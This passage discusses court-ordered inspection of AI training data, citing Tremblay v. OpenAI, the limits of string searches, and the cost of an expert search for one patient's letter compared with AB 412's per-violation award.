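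A court can order a developer to cooperate. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors, a federal court allowed the plaintiffs to inspect OpenAI's training data for unauthorised use of their work. Inspectors can look for a book in the data itself, whereas membership tests only estimate whether it is there. An inspection could also reveal sources that a company had left out of its public summary.

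Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training might search only for exact strings and miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typos. The patient's inspector would also have to look for near-copies of her letter. A search of the final training set would still miss a letter that the developer had collected and then filtered out, though she might object to its collection too.

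The main drawback is that she would have to sue before she could look, and her claim would have to survive long enough for a court to order an inspection. At an assumed $500 an hour, a technical expert who spent 80 hours on the search would cost $40,000, before any lawyers' fees. A group of successful novelists might consider this worthwhile. For one letter, the search would cost 40 times the $1,000 that AB 412 offered for a violation, and she might find that the developer had never used the letter.
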